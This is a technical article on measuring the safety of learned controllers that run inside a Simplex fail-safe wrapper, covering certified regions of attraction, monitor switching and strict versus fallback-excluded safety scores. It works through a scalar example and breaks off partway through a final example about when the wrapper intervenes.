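# Safety metrics for learned controllers with a fail-safe fallback

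## The learned controller, its fallback and the states that can be recovered

A learned controller is a program that operates a machine using a rule produced by training, such as a neural network that balances a pendulum or steers a delivery robot along a pavement. Learned controllers often perform better than hand-designed ones, but usually nobody can prove that they will keep the machine safe. Engineers therefore put a fail-safe wrapper around them. The wrapper has a monitor, a switching rule and a simpler controller, called the fallback, whose behaviour engineers can analyse. The fallback takes over when the machine is close to danger.

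Safety metrics for a learned controller with a fallback measure how reliably the machine stays out of danger and how much of that reliability comes from the learned controller itself. Many of them depend on checking whether the machine stays in states from which the fallback could still return it to its target. How useful this check is depends on which states those are and which controller they are defined for.

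### States, actions and the closed loop

The state of a machine is a list of numbers that suffices to predict how it will move. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, work with a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a horizontal, motor-driven arm. Its state has four entries, two angles and two angular velocities. The action is whatever the controller can set directly at each control cycle, here the voltage of the motor every 4 milliseconds. A policy, in the vocabulary of Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, is a function π that assigns an action to every state. With f for the physics of the machine, and leaving disturbances aside, one step of time looks like this:

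x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

The machine and the policy form a closed loop, since each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. An equilibrium is a state x* that does not change under the policy, so f(x*, π(x*)) = x*. For the pendulum, the target is the equilibrium with the rod upright and at rest.

A machine with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what follows:

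x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t).

The target is x = 0. With no action, the state grows by 10% at each step, much as a leaning rod falls faster the further it leans. The fallback's action u is limited to |u| ≤ 0.2. Close to the target, the fallback applies u = −1.1x, which brings the state to zero in one step. Further out, it applies the full 0.2 towards zero.

How far out can it still win? Take a positive x too large to cancel in one step. The next state is 1.1x − 0.2, and its distance from the number 2 is

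2 − x(t+1) = 1.1 (2 − x(t)).

The fallback recovers exactly the states with |x| below 2. If the state starts between 0 and 2, its gap from 2 grows by 10% per step. From 1.9, for example, the state falls to 1.89, then to 1.879, then faster, and reaches zero on the thirty-second step. At exactly 2, the push and the growth cancel, so the state stays there. Above 2, the excess over 2 grows by 10% per step, so the state grows without bound. Negative states behave symmetrically. No other rule could recover more states, because the fallback already applies the strongest push allowed, which is 0.2 against the state.

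### Attraction, invariance and Lyapunov functions

That interval is the fallback's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target:

A = { x₀ : x(t) → 0 as t → ∞, when x(0) = x₀ }.

The definition presupposes a controller. Swap the fallback for another one and the same machine has another region.

A forward-invariant set S is one that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside:

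x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as safe if it lies in a forward-invariant set that contains no forbidden state. Forward invariance is a weaker condition than attraction. For example, the interval from −2 to 2, including its endpoints, is forward-invariant under the fallback, but a state that starts at either endpoint never moves towards zero.

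Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, call stability a necessary condition for safety, whereas Hsu and colleagues hold that a system can be safe without being stable. The endpoint example supports Hsu and colleagues, because a state that stays at 2 never reaches its target but remains safe if the only limit is at 3. Stability still matters in practice, because the wrapper can rely on the fallback to bring the machine back only where the fallback stabilises it.

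To prove that a region attracts, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function. This is a continuous function V, zero at the target and positive everywhere else, that falls at every step of the closed loop:

V(x(t+1)) < V(x(t)) whenever x(t) ≠ 0.

V works like a store of energy that keeps draining. If V falls throughout a bounded set of the form V(x) ≤ c, the state cannot leave that set and must settle at the target, so no trajectories need to be simulated. In the scalar example, V(x) = x² meets this condition for every c below 4.

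For most nonlinear machines, nobody knows the exact region of attraction, and a convenient V certifies only part of it. Nesti and colleagues use an ellipsoid, the states with xᵀPx < 1 for a suitable matrix P, and describe it as a coarse under-approximation. Evaluations use the certified part, written R from here on. The next section explains how to obtain R. The scalar example is simple enough that R can be the whole region, |x| < 2.

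### Three nested sets

Suppose the scalar machine has a hard stop at 3, so the only stated limit is |x| ≤ 3. The states within that limit form the constraint set, but not all of them are safe.

Hobbs and colleagues give a clear counterexample: a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in the constraint set. But it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and braking at one g from that speed takes about 330 feet. With two feet left, the same brakes could prevent a crash only if the car were moving slower than about 8 miles per hour. The crash is already unavoidable, even though a log of constraint violations would still be empty.

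The wrapper needs the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback brings the machine back to its target without breaking a limit on the way. A robot may converge to its path but swing wide enough to hit something first, so Jäger and colleagues remove the forbidden states from the region of attraction. They add that the remaining set must be invariant, because removing only the forbidden states would leave states from which the robot later passes through them.

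The monitor has to act while the state is still recoverable. If it uses only the current state, it must trip some way inside the edge, because the learned controller may push the state past the edge in the step before the switch. Suppose the learned controller can push the state by up to 0.5 per step. From x, the worst next state is 1.1x + 0.5, which stays below 2 only if x is below about 1.36, so the monitor does not need to trip below that bound. If the switch takes effect one step late, the bound drops to about 0.78.

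*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of learned control in mobile networks, uses the same three sets but calls a different one "safe" than Hobbs and colleagues do. Anyone comparing papers has to check which set the word refers to.

| Set | Running example | Name in Hobbs and colleagues | Name in Al-Eryani |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that break no limit | −3 to 3 | constraint set | safe set |
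| States the fallback can recover within the limits | between −2 and 2 | safe set (under the backup controller) | recoverable set |
| States in which the monitor stays quiet | about −1.36 to 1.36 | region without switching | trigger set |

Al-Eryani calls it a common error to confuse the states that break no limit with the recoverable ones, and notes that a monitor that trips between the two is always too late. The recoverable set is strictly smaller than the set of states within the limit when the fallback's strongest push is less than (ρ − 1)·x_max, where ρ is the machine's growth factor and x_max is the limit. In the running example that product is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the fallback has only 0.2, so states between 2 and 3 are within the limit but cannot be recovered, as with the car. If the limit were 1.5, the product would be 0.15, the fallback could hold the machine at the boundary, and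 the two sets would coincide.

Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more authority than the learned controller, arguing that it could not otherwise undo what the learned controller did. The scalar example suggests that this requirement is stricter than recovery needs. There, the fallback has an authority of 0.2 and the learned controller 0.5, yet the fallback recovers from every state in which it takes over, provided the monitor trips at 1.36. Recovery is slow, however, taking more than sixty steps from the worst of these states.

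Whether a state is lost also depends on which controller is acting. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the term viability kernel for the states from which at least one controller could avoid failure forever. A controller with a push of 0.5 could bring the scalar machine back from anywhere up to the stop at 3. The learned controller could therefore, in principle, recover from a state of 2.5, although the fallback could not. The wrapper can guarantee recovery only from states that the fallback can recover from.

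### One cycle of the Simplex architecture

The standard wrapper is the Simplex architecture. Al-Eryani traces it to Seto and colleagues and to Lui Sha, whose 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

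*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a full control cycle. While the learned controller is active, it computes an action from the current state. Before the action goes to the motors, the monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the next state from the current state and the action. If the predicted state lies in R, the wrapper passes the action on. Otherwise, it discards the action and the fallback chooses another.

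Suppose the scalar machine is at 1.5 and the learned controller outputs +0.5. The predicted next state is 1.65 + 0.5 = 2.15, which is outside R, so the fallback pushes by −0.2 instead and the state goes to 1.45.

The guarantee follows by induction. The current state lies in R because the monitor accepted the action that led to it, so the fallback can recover from it whatever the learned controller proposes next. This holds only if the system starts inside R, the model predicts well, and the monitor checks each action before it is applied. Nesti and colleagues warn that a single bad action can carry the state out of R, and even out of the true region of attraction. Their monitor nevertheless checks only the current state. They justify this by the tight computing time and the wide margin their conservative ellipsoid leaves, and report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. In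 the scalar example, where R has no such margin, checking only the current state fails. The state reaches 2.15, the fallback takes over too late, and the machine hits the stop twenty steps later, even though the fallback pushes back throughout.

After the fallback takes over, the wrapper needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. The simplest rule is to return it as soon as the learned controller's action passes the check again. Hobbs and colleagues call this an unlatched design and warn of chatter, rapid changes in the output that can wear out actuators. The design has another drawback in the scalar machine. If the learned controller keeps pushing outward with 0.5, it regains control after three fallback steps, when the state is about 1.33, and moves the state to 1.97 in one step.

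The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets the threshold for returning control to the learned controller well inside the threshold for taking it away. Jäger and colleagues return control only when V(x) ≤ αc, where c marks the edge of an inner ellipsoid around the target and α lies between 0 and 1. Nesti and colleagues wait until xᵀPx has fallen to 0.1, compared with 1 at the edge of R. Applying the same ratio to the scalar example means waiting until |x| is below about 0.63, so the episode that began at 1.5 lasts eleven steps. These steps form a fail-safe interval, a run of steps in which the fallback chooses every action.

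The 2025 design by Jäger and colleagues kept the fallback in control for a fixed minimum time. Their 2026 design drops this minimum as needlessly conservative. In the cycle that returns control to the learned controller, the newer algorithm sends that controller's action without a prediction, so only the distance to the edge of R protects the machine during that step.

Some wrappers use an optimisation-based filter instead of a switch. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the learned controller chose. If the only requirement were that the next state stay in R, the filter would reduce the push of +0.5 at x = 1.5 to just under +0.35, whereas the switch replaces it with −0.2. Hobbs and colleagues say these filters intervene more smoothly and don't chatter, but need more computation. Jäger and colleagues, however, writing in 2026, list chatter near the boundary among the filters'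 faults. For evaluation, a bigger difficulty is that a trimmed action comes partly from the learned controller and partly from the filter, whereas under a switch each action comes from a single controller.

### R belongs to the fallback

The construction of R does not depend on the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues state that the high-performance controller's behavior has no effect on their switching mechanism, which depends only on the safe controller and its region of attraction. Engineers can therefore retrain the network as often as they like without changing the proof. However, a state's membership in R means only that the fallback could recover from it. The learned controller might not, and R is not invariant under the learned controller's actions.

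One learned controller for the scalar machine steers it to zero from anywhere within the limits. Another pushes outward with +0.5 at every step and, without the Simplex wrapper, would drive the machine from rest at zero past its stop in five steps. When either controller runs inside the wrapper with an accurate model, every state the machine visits lies in R.

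## Fixing the region of attraction before the test

An evaluator needs to fix R before the first run, because R determines which visited states count as safe. Except in cases as simple as the scalar machine, R is an estimate, and its size depends on the method, the model of the machine and the limits the evaluator includes. An evaluator who chooses these after seeing the runs can raise or lower a controller's score without changing the controller.

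### Too small or too large

Suppose the estimate for the scalar machine is only |x| < 1 instead of the exact |x| < 2. If a learned controller without a wrapper keeps the machine near x = 1.5 for a hundred steps, this counts as a hundred violations, although the fallback could have recovered the machine at every step. With a wrapper that predicts the next state, the state never leaves the small R, so no violations are logged, but the fallback takes over early. If the learned controller pushes outward with 0.5, the fallback takes over from x = 0.45 instead of 1.36. This raises the intervention count and usually reduces performance.

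Now suppose the estimate R is |x| < 2.5. A machine at 2.2 can no longer be recovered, but its state stays inside R for ten time steps, and all ten count as safe. On the seventeenth step it passes the hard stop at 3. Using the same R in a wrapper would do more harm than a wrong score, because the wrapper would approve the action that took the machine to 2.2.

Overestimation is therefore the more dangerous error. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) requires that an estimate never label an unsafe state as safe. With an underestimate, R lies inside the recoverable set, so the share of time steps spent in R is a lower bound on the share spent in recoverable states. The share spent in the constraint set, taken from the same log, is an upper bound. But a certified region has to be reasonably large for its score to be informative. For the controller hovering at 1.5,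 an R of |x| < 1 gives bounds of 0% and 100%.

### The quadratic estimate

The classical method starts at the target and works outward. The evaluator first linearises the closed loop under the fallback, replacing it near the target by x(t+1) = A x(t), where A holds the partial derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. If every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below one, this linear model converges from everywhere. The evaluator then picks a positive definite matrix Q, often the identity, and solves the Lyapunov equation

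AᵀPA − P = −Q

for P. The function V(x) = xᵀPx now falls by xᵀQx at every step of the linear model.

Solving this equation certifies local stability of the linearisation but gives no direct estimate of the region, as *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (2026) points out for neural network dynamics. Far from the target, motors saturate and the linear model no longer describes the machine. The last step is therefore to return to the nonlinear closed loop and look for the largest c such that V falls at every state with V(x) < c, except the target.

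In discrete time a state can jump across the region's boundary in a single step, so the evaluator also has to rule this out. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives a rule for doing so. Let X be a set around the target on which V provably falls, and let a larger set contain every state the machine can reach from X in one step. The part of the larger set outside X forms a shell, and c* is the smallest value of V on that shell. For any c below c*, the states in X with V below c form a certified region. From any of these states, the machine moves to a state with an even lower V. That state cannot lie in the shell, so the machine stays in X and V keeps falling.

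For the scalar machine, the fallback brings small states to zero in one step, so A = 0 and setting Q = 1 gives V = x². If the proof covers |x| ≤ 1.9, then c* is 3.61 and the certified region is |x| < 1.9. A proof on a wider X moves the region's bound closer to 2.

With more than one state variable, a quadratic V rarely does so well. Two scalar machines side by side, each with its own fallback, can recover from any point of a square with sides of 4, but the level sets of x₁² + x₂² are discs. The largest disc on which V falls has a radius of 2 and covers 79% of the square. The ball covers 31% of the region with four machines, 8% with six, and 0.03% with twelve. Richards and colleagues describe this as a shape mismatch, because the level sets of a quadratic function are ellipsoids and cannot match a region of another shape.

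There is also the matter of proving that V falls at infinitely many states. In 2017, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, did it with a grid. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, and the change in V varies by at most L per unit of distance, then it is enough to check a stricter condition at the grid points:

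V(next state) < V(x) − Lτ.

They started from a policy that was safe only near the target, collected data inside its certified region, and used it to improve both the policy and a statistical model of the machine. On a simulated pendulum, the certified region grew over 50 data points and stayed inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell. This was an early demonstration of safe learning with a certificate, but the pendulum had only two state variables. A grid with 100 points per axis has ten thousand points for two variables and a trillion for six. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) also notes that even spacing tends to require a huge number of samples, and instead verifies whole regions spanned by sampled states.

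When the dynamics are polynomial, sum-of-squares programming avoids sampling altogether. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative, so a solver that brings an inequality into that form has proved it for every state at once. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) uses this to estimate regions of attraction in continuous time, with the flight control laws of the F/A-18 fighter as one example. With the level fixed at 1, the solver looks for a V and a multiplier s, itself a sum of squares, such that

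s(V − 1) − ∇V·f − ε

is a sum of squares, where f is the rate of change of the state and ε is a small positive polynomial. Inside the region V is below 1, so the first term is zero or negative. The expression can then stay non-negative only if ∇V·f is negative, which means that V falls. Among the possible solutions, the solver prefers a V close to a function that describes a chosen safe set, so that the region fills as much of that set as it can.

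### Simulating from sampled starts

An evaluator can instead sample starting states without using V, run the closed loop from each and record which ones return. Xu and Tran (2025) did this in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* for neural networks that balance a pendulum on a cart. They trained one network on a simplified linear model without friction and another on a detailed model of their laboratory rig.

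Xu and Tran drew starting states with the cart within 0.2 metres of the centre of its track, the rod within 0.2 radians of upright, and velocities of up to 10 metres per second for the cart and 10 radians per second for the rod. Each simulation lasted 40 seconds. They counted a start as stabilised if the rod was within 0.05 radians of upright in the final second and the cart never strayed more than 0.2 metres from the centre. Of 80,979 starts, the network trained on the linear model stabilised 26,583 (33%) on that same model. On the detailed model, it stabilised 16,318 (20%), while the network trained on the detailed model stabilised 46,178 (57%).

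The drop from 33% to 20% matters most for an evaluator, because the controller is the same in both tests. Testing it on the better, more detailed model removed nearly two-fifths of the successes, so a region drawn from the linear model would have been too large. Tests on the real rig also supported the detailed model. The network trained on the linear model dropped the pendulum or ran off the track in three of five runs and oscillated rapidly in the other two. The network trained on the detailed model kept the pendulum up, even after taps that tilted it by about 14 degrees.

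The percentages are not shares of the region's volume, though. Xu and Tran first drew 5,000 starts uniformly, then added more in widening neighbourhoods around earlier successes to trace the outer edge. A different search pattern would have given different percentages for the same controllers. Their search also left the area around the target thinly sampled, and they assumed this area was stable because stable starts surround it. Sampling can at best bound the share of bad starts with a stated confidence, and only if the evaluator draws the starts independently from a fixed distribution.

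All three figures describe learned controllers. To obtain R for a wrapper, the evaluator has to run the same kind of simulation with the fallback in control.

### Neural certificates and Zubov's equation

A neural network can describe regions that an ellipsoid cannot. Richards and colleagues built V from a network whose structure makes it zero at the target and positive elsewhere. They trained it to separate states that return to the target from those that do not, and kept a level set as the region only where a separate check confirmed the decrease condition. Researchers still use training to propose a region and a verifier to determine how much of it to accept.

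Many recent methods take their training signal from a theorem of Zubov. It concerns a function W that is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a set, rises to 1 at the set's edge and satisfies

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the target. If such a W exists, the set is the entire region of attraction, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function may certify only a part. One solution adds up a power of the state's distance from the target along its whole future path and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A start that returns quickly has a small total. A start that never returns has an infinite one, and there W equals 1.

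Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train a controller and such a function together. Simulating every path to its end would be slow, so they simulate a short stretch and use the network to estimate the rest. They draw training states from inside the current estimate of the region and from places where the network's value is close to 1. Uniform draws would fail in high dimensions. On a cart-pole, for example, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box. In a further stage, they search for states where the decrease condition fails and retrain on them. Finally, they try to prove the condition with α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over whole boxes of states.

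The proof covers the band between a small inner level set and the outer one. It guarantees that every path starting in the outer set enters the inner set and stays there, but not that it converges to the target. The table gives average volumes over five training runs. The units differ between systems, so volumes are comparable only within a row.

| System | State variables | Region of Li and colleagues | Largest region from earlier methods | Check that the region passed |
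|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | formal proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | formal proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | 45 | search for counterexamples |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | 1.2 billion | none | sampled trajectories |

The evidence gets weaker as the volumes grow. The proof took about four seconds for the pendulum and 21 hours for the cart-pole. For the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of computing proved only that one inner set is forward-invariant. Li and colleagues also trained their controllers to have large regions of attraction, so part of each gain over earlier methods comes from a better controller rather than a better estimate. An evaluator certifying an existing fallback cannot count on that part of the gain.

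### Reachability and disturbances

Reachability analysis finds the states from which a system can reach a given set, or the states that the system can reach. Calculating backwards from zero shows that the scalar fallback can bring the state to zero in one step from |x| ≤ 0.18, in ten steps from |x| ≤ 1.23 and in thirty from |x| ≤ 1.89. These sets grow towards |x| < 2, so an exact calculation that stops early underestimates R. The evaluator must keep the fallback's rule fixed, because many reachability tools assume the best possible action at each state and can therefore include states from which the fallback cannot recover.

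For nonlinear machines, the standard tools solve a Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid, so the number of grid points again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. DeepReach (2021) instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation. The resulting region needs a separate check, like any other learned region.

Reachable sets are most useful when disturbances act on the machine, because one state then has many possible successors. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) includes a state in the region only if the machine respects all limits and converges under every admissible sequence of disturbances. This requirement can shrink the region considerably. If a gust can push the scalar machine by up to 0.05 per step, the fallback is certain to recover only states with |x| < 1.5, and the state settles within 0.05 of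 zero instead of at zero.

Serry and colleagues build their region by first enlarging a small ellipsoid to the highest level at which a verifier confirms that V falls by at least a fixed amount at every step. They then verify a neural region whose inner part lies inside that ellipsoid. To train the network, they approximate the reachable sets with 1,000 to 3,000 random trajectories per starting state.

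In three examples, they compared networks trained with the disturbance to networks trained without it. When verification also left out the disturbance, the networks trained without it gave the largest regions. When verification included the disturbance, those networks failed in two of the three examples, while the ellipsoids still passed and the networks trained with the disturbance gave the largest regions. An evaluator who chose the estimate with the largest region verified without the disturbance would therefore have had no certificate in two of the examples.

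### How much a learned region misses

*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, November 2026) provides the best recent measurement of both errors. It studies path-following controllers that cannot compute an action at zero speed or zero thrust, and tests them on a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled vehicle, and on a planar quadrotor. It estimates the region of attraction with two nested sets. The inner set has a quadratic boundary and passes a check based on interval arithmetic, which bounds a formula over whole boxes of states. The outer set is learned and tested only on samples.

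To estimate the true region for comparison, they simulated 50,000 states per case until each one converged or broke a limit. For methods that involve training, the shares below are averages over four training runs.

| Share of the simulated region covered | Unicycle on a circle | Unicycle on a sine curve | Planar quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified inner layer | 6.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Quadratic estimate, tested on samples | 8.3% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
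| Both layers together | 72.0% | 83.4% | 19.1% |

None of the 50,000 simulated states was a false positive, meaning a state inside an estimate but outside the simulated region. The remaining error is almost entirely underestimation. It is large on the quadrotor, where four-fifths of the states the controller can recover from lie outside the estimate, so a score based on that estimate could record violations for most recoverable states. An evaluator who accepts only the verified layer has almost no region left for the quadrotor.

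A false-positive share reported as 0.00% can still include some false positives. In each of the three cases, Malik and colleagues drew a million fresh samples and found one unsafe state in the combined estimates. With very high confidence, the unsafe part is therefore at most 0.0017% of the box of states they sampled from. For the quadrotor, the combined estimates fill about 14% of that box, so the limit is roughly 0.013% of the estimated region.

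They needed this direct test because checking the decrease condition would not have been enough. Even if sampling shows that V fails to fall on at most 0.05% of states, more than 0.05% of starts may fail to converge, as Kenanian and colleagues showed in 2019. This can happen because many paths may run into a small set of states. For example, suppose a machine on a line moves smoothly towards zero from everywhere between −2 and 2, except that it drifts outward in a thin band from 1.000 to 1.001 and in the mirror-image band on the other side. With V = x², the decrease condition fails on 0.05% of the states. But a machine that starts beyond either band moves inward to the band's outer edge and stays there, so half of all starts never reach zero.

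The direct test avoids this problem by following each sampled state until it enters the verified inner layer, from which return is certain as far as the verification holds. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) also builds on an independently certified inner set and statistically certifies the band around it.

Sampling also affects the size of the estimate. Malik and colleagues lower the boundary of the learned layer whenever their final test finds a state that breaks the decrease condition, which happened in seven of twelve training runs. The random draw in that test alone changed a run's coverage by up to 7 percentage points. Two evaluators following the same procedure for the same controller could therefore get noticeably different regions, which is another reason to fix R before scoring anything.

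### What to publish about R

A reader can interpret a safety score only if the evaluator names the controller that R belongs to and gives its version and action limits. For a wrapper, that controller is the fallback, and retuning the fallback requires a new R. If the wrapper builds its region while running, as in the 2026 design by Jäger and colleagues, the log should record which region applied at each step.

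The method matters because "certified" can refer to a formal proof, a search that found no counterexample or a set of simulated runs. If a region has layers supported by different evidence, as in the work of Malik and colleagues, the evaluator can publish a score for each layer. The model description should include the parameters, the time step and the disturbances allowed, because changing only the model changed the cart-pendulum results so much. The evaluator should also list the constraints that R takes into account.

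The known error should be given as two figures, the share of recoverable states that R leaves out and the share of R that is not recoverable, both measured in a simulation that was not used to build R. For the scalar machine, the complete entry is that R is |x| < 2, derived exactly for a fallback with |u| ≤ 0.2, a growth factor of 1.1, no disturbance and a hard stop at 3. A reader can also use this entry to work out the effect of a modelling mistake. If the real growth factor is 1.12, the fallback recovers only |x| < 1.67, and the score counts a sixth of R as safe even though the fallback cannot recover from those states.

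## Scoring safety with and without the fail-safe intervals

With R fixed, an evaluator can score a run from two facts about each time step: whether the state was in R and which controller chose the action. Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 steps inside a switching wrapper, with these counts:

| Controller choosing the action | Steps in R | Steps outside R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 891 | 9 | 900 |
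| Fallback | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Strict safety counts every step, whichever controller is active. Here 951 of the 1,000 steps are in R, so strict safety is 95.1%. Fail-safe-excluded safety leaves out the steps under the fallback, which gives 891 steps in R out of 900, or 99.0%. The unassisted safe fraction divides the same 891 steps by all 1,000, which gives 89.1%.

An operator needs strict safety to know how reliably the whole system stayed recoverable. Excluded safety shows a developer how the learned controller behaved while it was in charge. The unassisted safe fraction is the share of running time that the learned controller handled safely without help.

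Strict and excluded safety can also be scored per trajectory, as the share of runs that pass. A run passes the strict test if every time step lies in R, and it passes the excluded test if every time step outside the fail-safe intervals lies in R. The run above fails both tests because of the nine steps outside R under the learned controller.

Per-step and per-trajectory figures can differ widely. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) simulated a robot crossing a maze behind a safety filter, with 200 runs per method. The filter keeps a safety margin to allow for errors in its model of the robot. An existing method, which controls the error rate only on average over time, broke the filter's safety condition on 8.0% of steps, and a version of their own method broke it on 7.4%. These per-step figures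 alone would make the methods look nearly equal, but the estimated risk of an error larger than the margin rose above a 30% limit at least once in 65.5% of the existing method's runs and in none of theirs. The second measure concerns estimated risk rather than actual violations, so the two figures don't describe the same event.

### How the scores are related

Let ρ now stand for the intervention rate, the share of time steps at which the wrapper overrides the learned controller. Every step in R falls under one controller or the other, so strict safety per step is a weighted average:

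strict = (1 − ρ) × excluded + ρ × (safety during fail-safe intervals).

In the example, ρ is 0.1 and 60 of the 100 fallback steps are in R, so strict safety is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951. The first term, 0.891, is the unassisted safe fraction. Rearranging the identity gives the gap between the two scores:

excluded − strict = ρ × (excluded − safety during fail-safe intervals).

Leaving out the fail-safe intervals therefore raises the per-step score only if the machine is in R less often under the fallback than under the learned controller. That is the case here, and leaving them out raises the score by 0.1 × 0.39, or 3.9 percentage points. If all 100 fallback steps had been in R, strict safety would have been 99.1% and excluded safety still 99.0%, so leaving them out would have lowered the score slightly.

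Excluding the fail-safe intervals can never lower a trajectory's score. The test that excludes them checks a subset of the steps that the strict test checks, so any trajectory that passes the strict test also passes the test with exclusions.

A reader who has all three per-step scores can calculate the intervention rate, ρ = 1 − unassisted/excluded, and the safety during fail-safe intervals, (strict − unassisted)/ρ. Strict and excluded safety alone are not enough. For example, a strict score of 95.1% and an excluded score of 99.0% are compatible with any intervention rate from 3.9%, if every fallback step is outside R, to almost 100%.

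With several runs, the identity holds for pooled counts but generally not for averages of the runs' percentages. Suppose the learned controller handles all 100 steps of one run safely. In another 100-step run, it handles ten steps, five of them outside R, and the fallback handles the other 90 safely. The excluded scores are 100% and 50%, which average 75%, but the pooled score is 105 out of 110, or 95.5%. An evaluator should say whether a table reports pooled scores or averages.

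### Names and time shares in published evaluations

These scores have no standard names, and authors rarely publish both strict and excluded safety from the same log. More often they report one safety figure and a measure of how much the fallback was used. Jäger and colleagues (2026) count "safety violations" and "active HA interventions", where HA is the high-assurance controller, their fallback. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reports a collision rate and a "fallback frequency". *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots with a fallback, reports crashes, "disengagements" and the share of time the advanced controller was in control.

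The closest published relative of strict safety per step is the absolute safety rate. Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, define it as the proportion of time that the system spends outside a dangerous set:

α = (1/T) ∫ 1[s(t) is not dangerous] dt, with t running from 0 to T.

The bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The tests use drones and ships that must avoid collisions, so the dangerous set contains states in which something has already gone wrong. By this measure, the speeding car two feet from the wall still counts as safe. Replacing "not dangerous" with "in R" turns α into strict safety measured over time.

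Measuring safety by time rather than by steps matters when steps differ in length. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the learned policy also chooses how long to wait before the next update, and an override resets the wait to its minimum. Counting steps gives the fallback too much weight because its steps are shorter. If the learned controller in the 1,000-step example updated every 50 milliseconds and the fallback every 10, the fallback would be in control for 10% of the steps but only 2.2% of the time. Strict safety would be 98.2% by time, compared with 95.1% by steps.

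Qin and colleagues also define a relative safety rate, which compares a controller with a baseline:

β = (α₁ − α₂)/(1 − α₂).

Here α₁ is the value for the controller under test and α₂ is the value for the baseline, which in the paper is a controller that heads for its goal and ignores safety. A β of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that no unsafe time is left. For a wrapper, the baseline would be the learned controller running alone. If that controller kept the machine in R for 80% of the time alone and 95.1% with the wrapper, β would be 0.755, meaning that the wrapper removed about three-quarters of the unsafe time. Calculating β requires tests with the wrapper off.

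The relative rate β becomes unstable when the baseline is good. A drop from 99% to 98% gives β = −1, whereas a drop from 50% to 49% gives −0.02. If the baseline is never unsafe, β is undefined. Evaluators who report β should therefore also report both absolute rates.

### A wrapper that never lets go

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control forever once the wrapper has switched to it. Suppose the learned controller handles ten steps safely, the monitor rejects its next action, and the fallback then keeps the machine in R for the remaining 990 steps. Strict safety and excluded safety are both 100%. Only the unassisted safe fraction, at 1%, reflects how little of the run the learned controller handled.

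If the monitor rejects the first action, excluded safety per step is zero divided by zero, and the run passes the excluded test per trajectory because there are no steps to check. An evaluator should mark such runs as undefined and report how many there were, since counting them as passes would reward a controller for never being allowed to act. Similarly, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* calls for reporting fallback frequency alongside collision rate, since a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is of no use.

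Trakas and colleagues report a similar case. Their fallback is a wide safety margin, which the filter uses until the data justify a smaller one. With one choice of settings, the most cautious version of their method kept an average margin that rounded to 100% of the fallback's. It broke the safety condition on 0.0% of steps, but that score came almost entirely from the fallback, and the robot took 54.4 seconds to cross the maze, the same as with the fallback margin throughout.

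One of the paper's risk measures averages only over runs that at some point used a margin smaller than the fallback margin. The fallback margin is assumed to carry no risk, so including runs that never left it would lower the average. Excluding them makes the score harsher, as the identity implies for a fallback that is safer than what it replaces.

### The trigger decides the gap

The safety of the fail-safe intervals depends heavily on when the wrapper intervenes. For the earlier scalar machine with the same fallback, let R be |x| ≤ 1.5, a conservative subset of the exact region |x| < 2. Suppose the state is 1.45 and the learned controller outputs +0.1.

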